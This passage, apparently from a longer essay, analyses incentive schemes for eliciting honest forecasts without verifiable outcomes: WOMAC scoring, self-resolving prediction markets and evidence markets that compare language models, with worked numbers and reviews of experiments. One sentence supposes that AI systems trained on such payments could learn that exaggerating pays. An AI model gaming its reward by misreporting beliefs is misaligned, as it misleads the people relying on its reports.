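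Srinivasan and colleagues object to parallel markets mainly because they are wasteful. With ten reporters who have one sign each, a single market would on average give the right answer a final probability of 0.97. Two markets of five would each reach only 0.90. The city could combine the two results later, but reporters in one market could not build on evidence from the other or point out mistakes in it. Srinivasan and colleagues therefore prefer a single market in which a much later reporter supplies the label.

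The two markets also have to stay separate. If a reporter publishes their evidence or shares it with a friend in the other market, the evidence can still reach the label that determines the reporter's pay.

### Leaving the forecaster out

*WOMAC* (Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues, 2025) scores each person against a reference built from many other people's forecasts. The method is designed for forecasting competitions, which normally give the prize to whoever has the lowest total squared error against the actual outcomes.

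Outcomes are a noisy guide to skill. If an event with a 5% chance happens, a forecaster who said 6% has a squared error of 0.88, while a worse forecaster who said 30% has an error of 0.49. When only first place counts, forecasters may also do better by taking risks than by being honest. Suppose their forecasts of a quantity are close together, and the true value usually lands far above or far below them. A forecaster who moves just above or just below the rest will win nearly half the time.

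WOMAC stands for "Wisdom of the Most Accurate Crowd". To score Alice on question 7, the organisers set aside all of Alice's forecasts and everyone else's forecasts on question 7. They use the remaining forecasts and outcomes to fit a model that predicts outcomes from the other people's forecasts. Alice's label is the model's prediction from the others' forecasts on question 7. After doing the same for every forecaster and question, the organisers give the prize to the person whose forecasts have the smallest total squared distance from their labels.

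Competitions usually have more forecasters than questions, which makes a detailed model hard to fit. So Srinivasan and colleagues rank the other forecasters by their accuracy on the real outcomes and average the forecasts of the top few percent. If that average is 4% for the unlikely event, the forecaster who said 6% has a squared error of 0.0004, and the one who said 30% has a squared error of 0.068.

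They tested this version on two past competitions. One was the 2023 contest run by Astral Codex Ten, with 50 questions and 1,683 people who answered all of them. The other was the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, a US intelligence research programme, from which they used 58 questions and 304 people. They drew between 5 and 40 questions, scored everyone on them, and checked how well the scores predicted each person's squared error on 10 other questions. They did this 150 times for each number of questions.

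In both competitions, WOMAC scores predicted later accuracy better than ordinary scores did. The advantage was smaller in the Hybrid Forecasting Competition. In the Astral Codex Ten data, it narrowed as the number of questions grew, as expected, because luck matters less over many questions. Averaging the top 5% came closest to the real outcomes, but other cut-offs worked about as well. The test is fair because it measured later accuracy against real events. But it doesn't show whether forecasters would report honestly if WOMAC scored them, because these forecasters had entered competitions with ordinary scoring.

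The method keeps Alice's forecasts out of her own label. In the simpler version, the formula ranks the others on every question, including question 7, but still leaves Alice out. The organisers also tune the cut-off on the competition's data, which could let her forecasts slightly influence her label, but the cut-off makes little difference.

Alice can still affect her rivals' labels, and in a contest with one winner, hurting a rival can help her as much as improving her own result. The top 5% of the larger competition is about 84 people. If Alice were among them and moved a forecast by 0.3, she would shift her rivals' labels by less than 0.004. With 100 forecasters, the top 5% would be about five people, and the same move would shift the labels by about 0.06.

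Alice's arguments can still influence the label when her own forecasts are left out of it. If she posts a persuasive rationale and the best forecasters adopt her view, their average will reflect it. The theory behind WOMAC rules this out by assuming that forecasts are independent given the true probability.

Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium in an idealised contest that scores forecasters against the true probability, but they have not proved it for WOMAC itself. Their main example also assumes that forecasters start with no view about that probability, so they have no prior to pull their reports towards.

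When the prior is 0.5 and each person sees one sign, averaging does not remove the pull. The average belief of a large group will be about 0.68 if the programme worked and about 0.32 if it failed. Someone whose own belief is 0.8 therefore expects the average to be 0.8 × 0.68 + 0.2 × 0.32 = 0.608, the same as with a single hidden colleague. A fitted model could do better by learning from past outcomes that an average of 0.68 usually means the programme worked.

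The full version of WOMAC could be useful to the city because it never uses the outcome of the question it is scoring. The city could mix its question about the training programme with others that will have answers, use those answers to learn whose forecasts deserve weight, and apply the same weights to the programme question. But skill on the other questions would have to carry over to that one, and reporters who guessed which question had no answer could treat it differently.

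### What the label loses

The city can still read everything, including evidence hidden from the reference reporter, and use it in its decision. But hiding evidence reduces its effect on the label, most of all when only one person has it.

Suppose Reporter 1 obtains internal records showing that most of the trainees' new jobs existed only on paper, and lowers his belief to 0.1. Colleagues who have seen only the public figures believe 0.8. If the colleagues' belief is the label, an honest report of 0.1 scores -1.86 and repeating the public view scores -0.50, so Reporter 1 would do better to withhold the records. If the colleagues could read and check the records, they might also lower their belief to 0.1, and the honest report would then score -0.33.

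## Does the influence fade when the label comes from a later, better informed reporter?

Reporter 1 can earn something for his internal records only if the people who set the label have read them, but their having read them gives him some influence over the label. Srinivasan and colleagues accept this influence and try to make it too small to exploit. In their self-resolving prediction market, proposed in 2023 and published in 2025, the label comes from someone who has read the report and also learned a good deal that its author could not know.

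In the city's case, the public figure starts at 0.5. Reporters arrive one at a time, read all the earlier reports and state a probability, which becomes the new public figure. After each report, the city makes a random draw and closes the market with a small probability h. The final reporter's probability, r, becomes the label. A reporter who moved the figure from q₀ to q receives

β × [r ln(q/q₀) + (1 - r) ln((1 - q)/(1 - q₀))].

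This is Hanson's market scoring rule, with the payments for "yes" and "no" weighted by r because nobody will find out which is right. A reporter who moves the figure from 0.5 to 0.6 gains 0.101β if the market closes at 0.8 and loses 0.102β if it closes at 0.3.

The last k reporters receive a flat fee instead, because too little new information arrived after them. When they report, they don't know that they are among the last k. If the closing time were public, they would have no reason to be careful, and the final reporter would be choosing everyone else's label. Brown and McCormick call that last trader "extremely powerful" and conclude that the market has to close at an unpredictable time.

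Srinivasan and colleagues suggest setting h to 1/(T + k), where T is roughly the number of reporters the city wants to score. If T is 20 and k is 8, the market closes after each report with probability 1/28 and attracts 28 reporters on average. Each reporter then has a 75% chance of being followed by at least eight others, in which case their pay depends on what they reported. Otherwise they receive the flat fee whatever they said, so only the first case matters when they decide what to report.

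### The temptation to exaggerate

Suppose the public estimate is 0.5 and a reporter's evidence raises their own estimate to 0.6. If the files had contained stronger evidence, the reporter's estimate would have been 0.9, so a claim of 0.9 would be believable.

If the final reporter had no information and copied the figure, an honest report of 0.6 would produce a label of 0.6 and a log score of -0.673, while a claim of 0.9 would produce a label of 0.9 and a score of -0.325. The market subtracts the previous report's score, which is -0.693 in both cases, so the honest reporter would earn 0.020β and the exaggerator 0.368β.

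Suppose k more reporters arrive, each with a new sign that is right 70% of the time. A good sign multiplies the odds by 7/3 and a bad one multiplies them by 3/7. The false claim starts these reporters at odds of 9 to 1 instead of 3 to 2, which makes all later odds six times too high. But as signs accumulate in one direction, a factor of six makes less difference to the probability. The table shows what the exaggerator, who really believes 0.6, should expect.

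| Later reports (k) | Expected label after claiming 0.9 | Score for claiming 0.9 | Score for honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 | -0.325 | -0.673 |
| 3 | 0.833 | -0.472 | -0.673 |
| 5 | 0.790 | -0.566 | -0.673 |
| 7 | 0.755 | -0.645 | -0.673 |
| 8 | 0.739 | -0.678 | -0.673 |
| 20 | 0.641 | -0.894 | -0.673 |

Honesty becomes the better choice at k = 8, even though the lie still moves the expected label by almost 14 percentage points. By then the exaggerator loses more by stating a number far from the label than they gain by pulling the label towards that number.

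Smaller exaggerations are harder to deter. With eight later reports, a reporter who could pass for believing 0.7 would score -0.665, slightly better than by reporting honestly, and it takes 11 later reports to remove that gain. One who could pass for believing 0.61 would gain very slightly even with 20. A reporter whose evidence could justify any number could always gain from some small exaggeration, so Srinivasan and colleagues assume a limited list of possible signals, with a gap between the beliefs that any two of them produce.

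Because the market pays for the change from the previous figure, a reporter gains by pulling the label further in the direction of that change, even when the change is away from certainty. If the previous figure is 0.8 and the reporter's honest figure is 0.6, the reporter would be tempted to claim 0.5.

### How quickly a false report fades

Srinivasan and colleagues have a lemma that gives the size of the pull. It says that a reporter who believes p and claims q should expect the final belief to equal their own belief plus an adjustment towards the claim. With some rearrangement, the expected label is

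p + w(q - p),

where w is the share of the false claim that survives. To find w, take r(1 - r) as a measure of the final reporter's uncertainty. It is 0.25 when r is 0.5 and zero at certainty. Then w is the value of r(1 - r) that someone who really believed q would expect after the later reports, divided by its value before them, q(1 - q). For a claim of 0.9 and eight later signs, uncertainty would fall from 0.090 to an expected 0.042. So w is 0.46, and the expected label is 0.6 + 0.46 × 0.3 = 0.74.

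An honest report has q = p, so the adjustment disappears. If the city hides the report, the same formula applies with the prior in place of q, because the final reporter then reasons as if the earlier reporter had seen nothing. The 0.608 in the example of the hidden colleague came from this calculation. A final reporter with enough information of their own therefore remedies both exaggeration and shading towards the prior.

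The lemma requires the city to know exactly what signals everyone might receive. Srinivasan and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the adjustment that needs only two numbers:

(1/4) × ((1 - η)/η - η/(1 - η)) × (1 - δ)^k.

The first number, η, is the smallest probability of any possible signal, across all reporters and both answers. If η is tiny, a reporter may be able to claim very rare and powerful evidence, so the possible adjustment is larger. The second, δ, measures how informative the weakest reporter's signal is. It is defined using the Bhattacharyya coefficient, which is calculated by multiplying each possible signal's probability if the answer is yes by its probability if the answer is no, taking the square root, and adding up the results. The coefficient is 1 for a useless signal and 0 for one that settles the question, and every reporter's coefficient must be at most 1 - δ.

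A sign that is right 70% of the time has η = 0.3 and a coefficient of 2 × √(0.7 × 0.3) = 0.917, so each later report lowers the limit by about 8%. A sign that is right 60% of the time has a coefficient of 0.980, so each later report lowers the limit by 2%. The table shows how many later reports are enough to guarantee an adjustment of at most 0.01.

| Accuracy of each sign | Later reports needed |
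|---|---|
| 90% | 11 |
| 80% | 21 |
| 70% | 45 |
| 60% | 149 |

These numbers are conservative because the limit has to cover the worst case. If the public figure is 0.5 and a reporter with a bad 70% sign claims a good one, 34 later reports are enough to bring the adjustment below 0.01, while the limit requires 45. But the required number still rises steeply as the evidence gets weaker, and evidence about the effects of a training programme is usually weak. With k = 45 and T = 20, the market would attract 65 reporters on average, and each would have an even chance of receiving the flat fee. With k = 149, it would attract 169. A single city programme is unlikely to have that many people with new information about it.

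Srinivasan and colleagues mention ways to manage with fewer. A city with k trusted reporters could put them at the end of the market. It could also drop flat fees and make h small enough that each reporter expects the end to be far off, though a few would then be scored by someone who arrived just after them. Srinivasan and colleagues also recommend averaging the reports of several final reporters, since any one may be careless or uninformed.

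### What the equilibrium promises

The main theorem is that, with enough later reports, it is a perfect Bayesian equilibrium for everyone to state their true belief and trust the reports before theirs. If the city knows how far apart the possible signals are, it can choose k so that anyone who lies loses money on average. If it doesn't know, it can choose k so that no one gains more than some small ε by lying.

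The theorem has demanding conditions. Reporters must share a prior, reason perfectly and care only about average pay. Their signals must be conditionally independent, and each must carry a minimum amount of information. Apart from that minimum, these are the usual conditions for honesty in ordinary prediction markets, which do have an outcome to base pay on.

The formula for the k that makes every lie unprofitable also appears to fail when the public figure is close to 1. For reporters with 70% signs it gives k = 6, whatever the current figure. That is more than enough at 0.5. But if the figure is 0.99 and the next reporter sees another good sign, an honest report of 0.996 has an expected payment of 0.0021β, while claiming a bad sign and lowering the figure to 0.977 has an expected payment of 0.0024β. Six more signs do little to change a belief that close to certainty, so about three quarters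 of the lie's effect remains. A seventh later report would make this lie unprofitable, but the number needed keeps rising as the figure approaches 1.

This happens because one step in the proof assumes that a reporter's belief is no more extreme than a single signal could make it, which stops being true once earlier reports have accumulated. A market long enough to have many later reports will often reach such extreme figures. The amounts at stake are tiny, so the version that allows a gain of ε is safer to rely on. For that version, Srinivasan and colleagues recommend leaving out public figures very close to 0 or 1.

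Blank agreement is less attractive in a self-resolving market than in classical peer prediction, where the city's reporters could all say "good" and earn more than they would by being honest. If everyone in a self-resolving market repeats the same number, the public figure doesn't move after the first report, so later scored reporters earn nothing, whereas honest reporters expect to earn something. Blank agreement is still an equilibrium, because a reporter who expects everyone else to repeat 0.7 can only lose by reporting a different number.

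This comparison assumes that gathering evidence takes no effort. Late in a market, an honest report may earn very little, as the example at 0.99 shows, while someone who repeats the current figure avoids the work and still has a chance of the flat fee. Srinivasan and colleagues list the effort of gathering evidence among the open problems.

The choice of reference reporter matters a great deal. To pay people sooner, the city might score each reporter against whoever comes k places later instead of waiting for the market to close. If k is even, reporters can then alternate between 0 and 1. Each makes the largest possible change to the previous figure and agrees perfectly with their reference reporter, so the formula awards them an infinite payment. More cautious reporters could alternate between 0.01 and 0.99. Each would earn 4.5β, or $450 with a multiplier of $100, without giving the city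 any information.

A single final label prevents this. The changes then cancel out as in Hanson's market, so a city that starts at 0.5 with a multiplier of $100 pays at most $69 in total, plus the flat fees. Srinivasan and colleagues also suggest keeping k secret or choosing the reference reporters at random. Brown and McCormick think that a rolling version might work if it picked new reference reporters at unpredictable times.

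Brown and McCormick expect it to be harder to open such a market to anyone who wants to join. The theorem assumes that each person reports once. In an open market, a reporter could exaggerate and then submit several of the later reports under other names. Those reports would reinforce the exaggerated claim instead of diluting it.

### When later reporters also read the reasons

All of this concerns probabilities reported without rationales. Near the end of *Tell Me Why*, Srinivasan and colleagues sketch a version for reports with rationales, which combines the self-resolving market with their deliberation mechanism. The city does the supervisor's job, which includes committing to ignore reports without rationales. The process ends at a random point, the city's last recorded figure becomes the label, and reporters earn money for moving the city's figure towards it.

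Srinivasan and colleagues give two reasons to expect honesty. First, if the chance of stopping is small enough, the final figure will usually come long after any particular report, so a reporter has little hope that the city will still be misled when the process stops. Second, when people submit reasons, later reporters can read the misleading ones and correct them. Srinivasan and colleagues do not state a theorem for this version.

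A theorem would need to account for the city's own incentive, because the city now sets the label that determines how much it pays. If its figure rises from 0.5 to 0.9 with a multiplier of $1,000, it owes $368 in total. If it then persuaded itself to return to 0.5 before the end, it would owe nothing in total. A language model in the supervisor's role would not have this financial incentive.

More fundamentally, the two halves of the design rest on conflicting assumptions about information. The market works only if every later reporter adds at least a minimum amount of new information, because this dilutes a false report. Rationales are useful because reporters' information overlaps, but in the overlap model each later signal contains less new information than the one before.

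Srinivasan and colleagues do not work out the consequences, but their two models contain everything needed for the calculation. In the limit on the adjustment, each later report contributes a factor equal to its Bhattacharyya coefficient. In the overlap model, a reporter whose signal is new only in the fraction f contributes exp(-fm/4), where m is the signal strength. Multiplying these factors for all later reporters gives

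exp(-(m/4) × S),

where S is the sum of all their new fractions. With independent signals every fraction is 1, so S grows without limit and the factor falls to zero. With overlap, S stops growing.

Take m = 1, an overlap of 0.2 and a = 1. The new fractions are 1, 0.8, 0.64 and so on, which add up to at most 5 however many people report. The fractions after the first reporter add up to at most S = 4, so the first reporter's factor cannot fall below exp(-1) = 0.37. Those after the fifth add up to at most 1.64, so the fifth reporter's factor cannot fall below 0.66.

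These are lower bounds on the fading factor in the limit, and the real influence of a false report could be lower. Applying the adjustment lemma to the same signals gives that influence directly. The table shows the results for the reporter who believes 0.6 and claims 0.9, assuming the public figure is 0.5 when they arrive and the market runs forever.

| Position of the reporter | New information still to come (S) | Floor under the fading factor | Share of the false claim that survives | Score for claiming 0.9 (honesty scores -0.67) |
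|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | 0.37 | 0.33 | -0.77 |
| 3 | 2.56 | 0.53 | 0.50 | -0.66 |
| 5 | 1.64 | 0.66 | 0.65 | -0.55 |

The first reporter would lose by making this claim, but the third and all later reporters would gain, whatever the values of h and k, because too little new information is left to dilute the influence. This result depends on the numbers chosen. If new information runs out more slowly, with a = 0.5, the floors fall to 0.15 for the first reporter and 0.30 for the fifth. But some influence remains as long as S is finite.

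### Can later reporters correct false reasons?

The calculation assumes that later reporters believe what they read and add their own evidence. When reports include written reasons, later reporters can also recognise false claims about evidence they know themselves. So although overlap stops false claims from fading, it also helps the city by increasing the number of people who can recognise them. In the example with an overlap of 0.2 and a = 1, each additional reporter knows a fifth of whatever part of the first reporter's evidence nobody else has yet seen. After ten additional reporters, only 11% of that evidence is still known to the first reporter alone.

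Suppose Reporter 1 claims the payroll records are worth 2.0 in log odds when they are worth only 0.8. Together with the interviews, this takes the public figure to 0.92 instead of 0.77. A later reporter who has the same records can explain the mistake and bring the figure back to 0.77. If the final figure then averages 0.77, this reporter earns 0.101β for the correction without any new evidence. Reporter 1 earns 0.051β, compared with 0.152β for an honest report. The payments therefore reward people for catching errors, provided the correction convinces the city and lasts until the end.

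A later report that merely contradicts the first may not convince the city, since a dishonest reporter can also earn money by "correcting" an honest one. The records would help settle which reporter is right. Even a successful correction may not remove all of the first report's influence, as happened in the experiments with false stories.

Later reporters have no way to notice some other lies. If Reporter 1 invents an interview, nobody else has a record of it to compare. If Reporter 1 hides having used the payroll records, a later reporter who counts them again sees no conflict. Every later reporter who trusts the written reasons will repeat the error. Correction therefore works best when the lie exaggerates evidence that several people have, and worst when only one person claims to have the evidence, which is also when the city most needs the reporter to be honest.

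In *Collective intelligence in science*, Osipov and Osipov (2026) propose a market that relies even more on shared reasons. Everyone starts with the same amount of play money and trades on a scientific hypothesis while discussing it in a chat. When trading stops, a random draw settles the market as "true" with probability equal to the final price. Participants then receive real rewards in proportion to their play money.

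Their example shows how much bare probabilities can leave out. Suppose exactly one of three possibilities is true, each with probability 1/3, and the hypothesis is the first. One expert knows that the second is false and another knows that the third is false, so together they know that the hypothesis is true. But each alone gives the hypothesis a probability of 1/2. If they exchange only these numbers, their conclusion depends on how much they assume their evidence overlaps. They reach 1 if they assume they have ruled out different possibilities, 1/2 if they assume they have ruled out the same one, and about 0.69 if they consider every degree of overlap equally likely.

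In the chat they can say what they know. This example shows the incentive for the first expert, who can buy at 1/3, post the proof that the second possibility is false and expect the price to rise to 1/2. Osipov and Osipov argue that such a market can reach an equilibrium in which people share their information directly and trade as if the truth would settle the bets.

The expert in this example makes money by changing the label, which is useful to everyone else as long as the post is true. But a convincing false proof would also raise the price, and its author would keep the profit unless somebody exposed it before trading stopped. The proposal therefore works best for arguments that other participants can check, such as mathematical proofs.

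### What the experiments found

Srinivasan and colleagues have not tested their market and call empirical tests the most important next step. The published experiments used a simpler design that scored everyone against the closing price, with no flat fee and no minimum number of later reports. In theory, that design gives traders more reason to mislead one another.

Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams (2018), in *Self-resolving information markets*, asked whether people would behave differently without an outcome to bet on. They predicted that traders in a self-resolving market would still take the question at face value. The risk is that traders might stop considering the question and act as if they were in the contest to which the economist John Maynard Keynes compared the stock market, where people try to guess what average opinion expects average opinion to be. But Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams reasoned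 that to guess what others will do, traders need something that everybody notices, and the only obvious candidate is the question itself. Traders would therefore expect others to take it at face value too.

The experiment had six participants, four students in England and two professionals in Australia. In each of ten rounds, the researchers randomly divided them into two markets of three people. In both markets, participants traded on the chance of drawing a black ball from the same imaginary urn. They learned the colour of one randomly drawn ball a minute, five in all, and traded with 1,000 points under Hanson's scoring rule. One market paid according to the true share of black balls, and the other according to its own closing price. Each market closed at a random moment between one and two minutes after the last draw, and participants did not know about this interval. Each participant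 started with £10 and could gain or lose money by trading.

| Measure | Ordinary markets | Self-resolving markets |
|---|---|---|
| Volatility (standard deviation of the price) | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Average squared error of the closing price | 0.033 | 0.012 |
| The same, without round 9 | 0.014 | 0.013 |

The two closing prices in a round differed by about 14 percentage points on average. The self-resolving markets were much more accurate overall, but nearly all of the difference came from round 9, when the urn had 28% black balls. The self-resolving market closed at 24% and the ordinary one at 72%, which is the share of white balls, so perhaps somebody mixed up the colours. In the other nine rounds the two kinds of market were about equally accurate.

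Twenty markets with the same six people are too few for statistical conclusions, as Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams acknowledge. Afterwards, two of the six could not clearly explain how the two types of market differed. The instructions for the self-resolving market said its price represented the market's judgment in light of the samples, which may have encouraged people to take the question at face value. One participant said they had bet on the samples in both types because they couldn't think of anything else to do.

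This is encouraging for the city in one respect, because the traders seem to have used their information honestly even though, with only three in each market, little new evidence would have diluted a false signal. But they had only a few minutes with an unfamiliar game. Professional reporters who took part every week, or AI systems trained on the payments, would have much longer to discover that exaggerating earns them more.

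Ahlstrom-Vij (2020) repeated the comparison in a second paper, *Self-resolving information markets*. Matching markets had significantly more similar price paths than markets paired at random, and the two kinds of market were practically equal in accuracy.

Neither experiment had participants exchange written reasons. Osipov and Osipov describe a laboratory study that comes closer, in which traders used play money to bet on the order in which three genes activate one another. When each trader's information was private and others could learn about it only from prices, the market failed to combine the information in half the cases. When all the information was public, the final price matched the correct probability every time, even when the experimenter released the information gradually. But the experimenter supplied that information, so nobody could invent or distort it.

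The best evidence on how long a false signal lasts comes from ordinary prediction markets. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) made random trades that shifted the prices in 817 markets, then recorded the prices every hour. The trades contained no information, so well-informed traders could expect to profit by reversing them. The effects faded somewhat but were still visible after 60 days. Prices were harder to shift in markets with more traders, more trading and an outside source of probability estimates. A market on the city's training programme would probably have few traders, and it would have no outside estimate to help correct the price.

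## What if the submitted evidence itself decides the label?

In a self-resolving market, a reporter's reasons can change the label only by changing what later reporters believe. In the evidence markets of Hossain and colleagues, the submitted evidence can affect the label much more directly. When no outside event will settle a question, the market counts how many submitted items support each answer and bases the label on that count.

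Their main example is a comparison of language models. Two of the paper's authors work at Gensyn, a company whose blog post *Markets That Explain Themselves* describes a market on whether GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4.6 is better at reviewing indemnification clauses, which determine who pays for certain losses under a contract. Gensyn argues that fixed tests are a poor guide because they leak into training data and cover only a narrow range of tasks. A lawyer can instead submit a clause that one model misreads and the other reads correctly.

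Each item of evidence in this market is a test question with its correct answer, and supports every model that answers correctly. Reporters can submit questions, bet on which model will win, or both. The market closes when it has K questions, a number its creator chooses.

Call the models A and B. If A answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly and B answers 600, their shares of support are 0.9 and 0.6. The market then draws the winner in a softmax lottery, in which each model's chance is proportional to exp(share/T). With two models, A's chance of winning is

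1 / (1 + exp(-lead/T)),

where the lead is A's share minus B's. The temperature T controls how strongly the lottery favours the leader. When T is close to zero, the leader almost always wins. When T is large, the lottery is close to a coin toss.

### Beliefs that depend on what one submits

In this market, a reporter's belief about who will win the lottery depends on which questions that reporter submits. By contrast, someone who bets on an election can't change the result by keeping a poll to themselves.

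Suppose K is 1,000, the market already has 950 questions, and models A and B are level. A reporter holds 50 more questions, 25 that only A can answer and 25 that only B can answer. If she submits them all, the models stay level and A's chance is 0.5. If she submits only the 25 that favour A, and other people fill the remaining 25 places with questions that favour neither model, A finishes with a lead of 0.025. At T = 0.01, that lead raises A's chance to 0.92. A proper scoring rule does not prevent this, because 0.92 is an honest report once her selective submission has raised A's chance to that level.

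The purpose of the temperature is to limit this influence. At T = 1, the same lead raises A's chance only to 0.506. Hossain and colleagues prove that withholding can shift a reporter's beliefs about the result by at most

(items held) / (T × K).

For someone who holds 50 of the 1,000 items, the total size of the changes in all the alternatives' chances is at most 0.05 at T = 1 and 0.01 at T = 5. With two models, any increase in one's chance is matched by an equal decrease in the other's, so A's chance can change by at most half as much, or 0.025 at T = 1 and 0.005 at T = 5.

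With two models, withholding one question changes the lead by at most 2/K, which happens when a question that only A answers replaces one that only B answers. For 50 questions, that comes to 0.1. A's chance in the lottery rises fastest when the models are level, by 1/(4T) for each unit of lead. At T = 1, the largest possible change in A's chance is therefore 0.1/4 = 0.025.

The creator of the market needs to know only how large a collection any one person might hold, not which model the later questions will favour. A larger collection requires a higher temperature. If somebody might hold 300 of the 1,000 questions, the temperature must be 30 to keep the limit at 0.01.

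### The price of a blunt lottery

With shares of 0.9 and 0.6, A wins the lottery with probability 0.574 at T = 1 and 0.515 at T = 5. At T = 30, the probability is 0.5025, so a model that answers 50% more questions than its rival would lose almost half the time.

No other formula could do much better than the softmax lottery. A leads by 300 questions if the models start level and 150 questions switch from supporting only B to supporting only A. If no batch of 50 switches may change A's chance by more than 0.025, the three batches can raise it from 0.5 to at most 0.575, and the softmax lottery already gives 0.574.

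Removing the element of chance doesn't help either. *Crowdsourced Outcome Determination in Prediction Markets* (Freeman, Lahaie and Pennock, 2016) studies markets in which a group of arbiters votes on what happened. Each share pays, in dollars, the fraction of arbiters who voted "yes", rather than one dollar or nothing, so one arbiter among m can change its value by at most 1/m dollars. The payment doesn't depend on a random draw. But if no small group can change the payment much, it still has to respond weakly to a moderate lead.

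Hossain and colleagues reply that the creator can read the tally directly and choose the model with more support, using the lottery only to determine payments. Gensyn calls the lottery "only the payout engine". As long as reporters have an incentive to submit all their evidence, the creator can calculate whatever they like from the full collection.

The reply works for someone who only wants to use the evidence. A lawyer choosing a model can see that A leads by 900 to 600 and look up the kinds of clause each model misreads, whatever the lottery's result. But the temperature protects only the lottery. Suppose each question supports exactly one model and A is ahead by 505 to 495. Withholding 20 questions could reverse that order while changing A's chance in the lottery by no more than 0.002 at T = 5. A company that sells model B would care about the order, which no choice of T makes harder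 to change.

The tally also depends on how many people search for each model's mistakes. Suppose both models misread 2% of ordinary clauses, but A is better known and ten times as many people search for its mistakes. The market would collect far more failures by A, and the tally would favour B although the models are equally good. Gensyn argues that the collected questions are themselves the answer to which model is better. These questions show where each model fails, but measuring how often it fails would require a representative sample.

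The city would have a further problem because every item counts equally. For a policy question, Gensyn suggests using studies, natural experiments and administrative datasets as the items. Payroll records covering every trainee would count only as much as a weak study of a dozen trainees, and three such studies would outweigh the records. Gensyn acknowledges that the evidence bears less directly on the answer for policy questions than for model comparisons, and leaves it to whoever verifies the evidence to close that gap.

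### Paying for the evidence and the belief

The market uses the payment described earlier, β_new ln q_new - β_old ln q_old, in which better evidence lowers the multiplier β. To see what it rewards, let x be the amount by which a reporter's evidence lowers β, and let q be that reporter's honest belief about each outcome. Replacing β_new with β_old - x and averaging over the outcomes gives an expected payment of

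β_old × Σ q ln(q/q_old) + x × (-Σ q ln q).

The first part is Hanson's payment for improving the probability, and the second is the payment for evidence, which depends on the entropy of the reporter's belief. A reporter whose evidence lowers β from 100 to 90 earns $6.93 for it at even odds and $1.99 when the odds are 95 to 5. Reporters earn the same total whether they submit the evidence and the belief together or one after the other.

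When an outside event settles the question, the guarantee is exact because q does not depend on what the reporter submits. The reporter can increase the expected payment only by increasing x, which means submitting everything.

When the tally settles the question, withholding an item changes q as well as x, and the first part of the payment might rise by more than the second part falls. Hossain and colleagues prove that the gain from withholding can't exceed

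β₀ × (3 ln(1/p) + 2) × (items held) / (T × K),

where β₀ is the starting multiplier and p is the smallest chance that the lottery could ever give an alternative. With two models, p is at least exp(-1/T)/2. The table applies the formula to a reporter who holds 50 of the 1,000 questions, with β₀ = $100. The third column shows what somebody would expect to earn by moving the market from 0.5 to A's correct chance, given final shares of 0.9 and 0.6.

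| Temperature | A's chance of winning | Payment for the correct belief | Limit on the gain from withholding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.953 | $50.23 | $1,704 |
| 1 | 0.574 | $1.11 | $35.40 |
| 5 | 0.515 | $0.04 | $4.68 |
| 20 | 0.504 | under $0.01 | $1.06 |

The creator can make the limit as small as they like by raising the temperature, but this shrinks the payment for an accurate belief even faster. At T = 5, the guarantee allows a gain of up to $4.68 in a market that pays four cents for the right answer.

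The actual incentive to withhold evidence is much smaller than this limit. Suppose the reporter with 25 questions for each model, at T = 1, expects A to finish at 0.9 to 0.6 if she submits them all. Withholding the 25 that favour B would raise her payment for the belief from $1.11 to about $1.30. But if the 50 questions together lower β by 10, she would also lose about $3.40 of her payment for evidence. She would gain by withholding only if those 25 questions earned less than about one cent each.

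Gensyn counts it as an advantage that the market pays most for evidence when it is most uncertain. It is one when an outside event settles the question, but a high-temperature lottery keeps the market uncertain however clear the evidence becomes. At T = 5, A's chance would be only 0.55 even if A answered every question and B answered none. Evidence that lowers β from 100 to 90 would then still earn $6.88. The odds can reach 95 to 5 only if the temperature is below about 0.34. A creator who wants to stop paying for superfluous questions would have to make β level off as questions accumulate.

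Most traders are used to buying shares instead of stating probabilities, so Hossain and colleagues also describe an equivalent market maker. Each share in a model pays one dollar if that model wins, and the log odds of the price equal the difference in shares sold divided by β. Lowering β therefore moves the price further from 50%, even if nobody trades. If A's price is 70% and somebody's evidence lowers β from 100 to 90, the price rises to 72%, even if that evidence favours B. Traders can profit by correcting this, but until they do, the price is a misleading summary of the evidence.

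*Market Making with Decreasing Utility for Information* (2014) describes an earlier design that also lowers liquidity as information becomes public, so that people earn less for repeating what everyone can find out. But this design aims to keep the information already in the price.

### What the guarantee leaves out

The theorem covers one reporter who has a fixed collection of genuine items and chooses which to submit. It doesn't cover a reporter who can fabricate items, because that reporter's collection isn't fixed. As Gensyn says, paying for evidence gives people a reason to manufacture it, and here a convincing fake can both earn a payment and influence the result.

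Somebody could skew the tally with genuine questions by searching for ones that only A can answer and filling 500 of the 1,000 places with them. If the other 500 favoured neither model, A would finish with a lead of 0.5. At T = 5, A's chance in the lottery would be only 0.525, but anyone who read the tally would see A winning by a wide margin.

The proof also assumes that everyone else's later items stay the same, apart from those that replace what the reporter withheld. In practice, other people might learn from a clever question that A misreads a whole class of clauses, and they could then submit hundreds of similar questions. Withholding the original question could therefore have a much larger effect than the theorem allows.

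The limit also does not apply to groups. At T = 5, ten people with 50 questions each can shift the result by at most 0.01 individually, but by up to 0.1 together. One person with ten such accounts has the same influence, and the creator would not see a large holder who called for a higher temperature.

The payment formula also leaves out existing bets, because it covers only what a reporter earns from the current trade. Someone who already owns 10,000 shares in A gains $100 on average for every percentage point they add to A's chance. With 50 questions to withhold, they could gain up to $250 at T = 1 and $50 at T = 5. Freeman and colleagues deal with the same conflict in their voting market by paying arbiters enough to outweigh what they could gain by lying. This requires a cap on how much each arbiter spends on shares and a trading fee, which helps fund the payments and prevents anyone from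 buying huge numbers of nearly worthless shares. They also suggest assigning arbiters only after trading ends, so that a manipulator can't choose a market in advance. An evidence market can't do this, because its reporters choose where to submit evidence while trading is still open.

Finally, the theorem doesn't account for the work of gathering evidence. With β₀ = $100, the $69 limit on the total payment comes to about seven cents for each of 1,000 questions. If each question took a lawyer $50 worth of work, the creator would need a budget of $50,000 and a β₀ of about $72,000. Even then, questions that take less work might fill all the places before the lawyers finished theirs. Hossain and colleagues list the cost of gathering evidence among the open problems.

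### Deciding which items count

The market also needs a rule for how much each accepted item lowers β. For model comparisons, Hossain and colleagues propose a discriminative score, which is the number of models that get a question wrong divided by the number that get it right, or zero if none get it right. With four models, a submitter therefore earns much more for a question that only one model gets right, which scores 3, than for a question that only one gets wrong, which scores 1/3.

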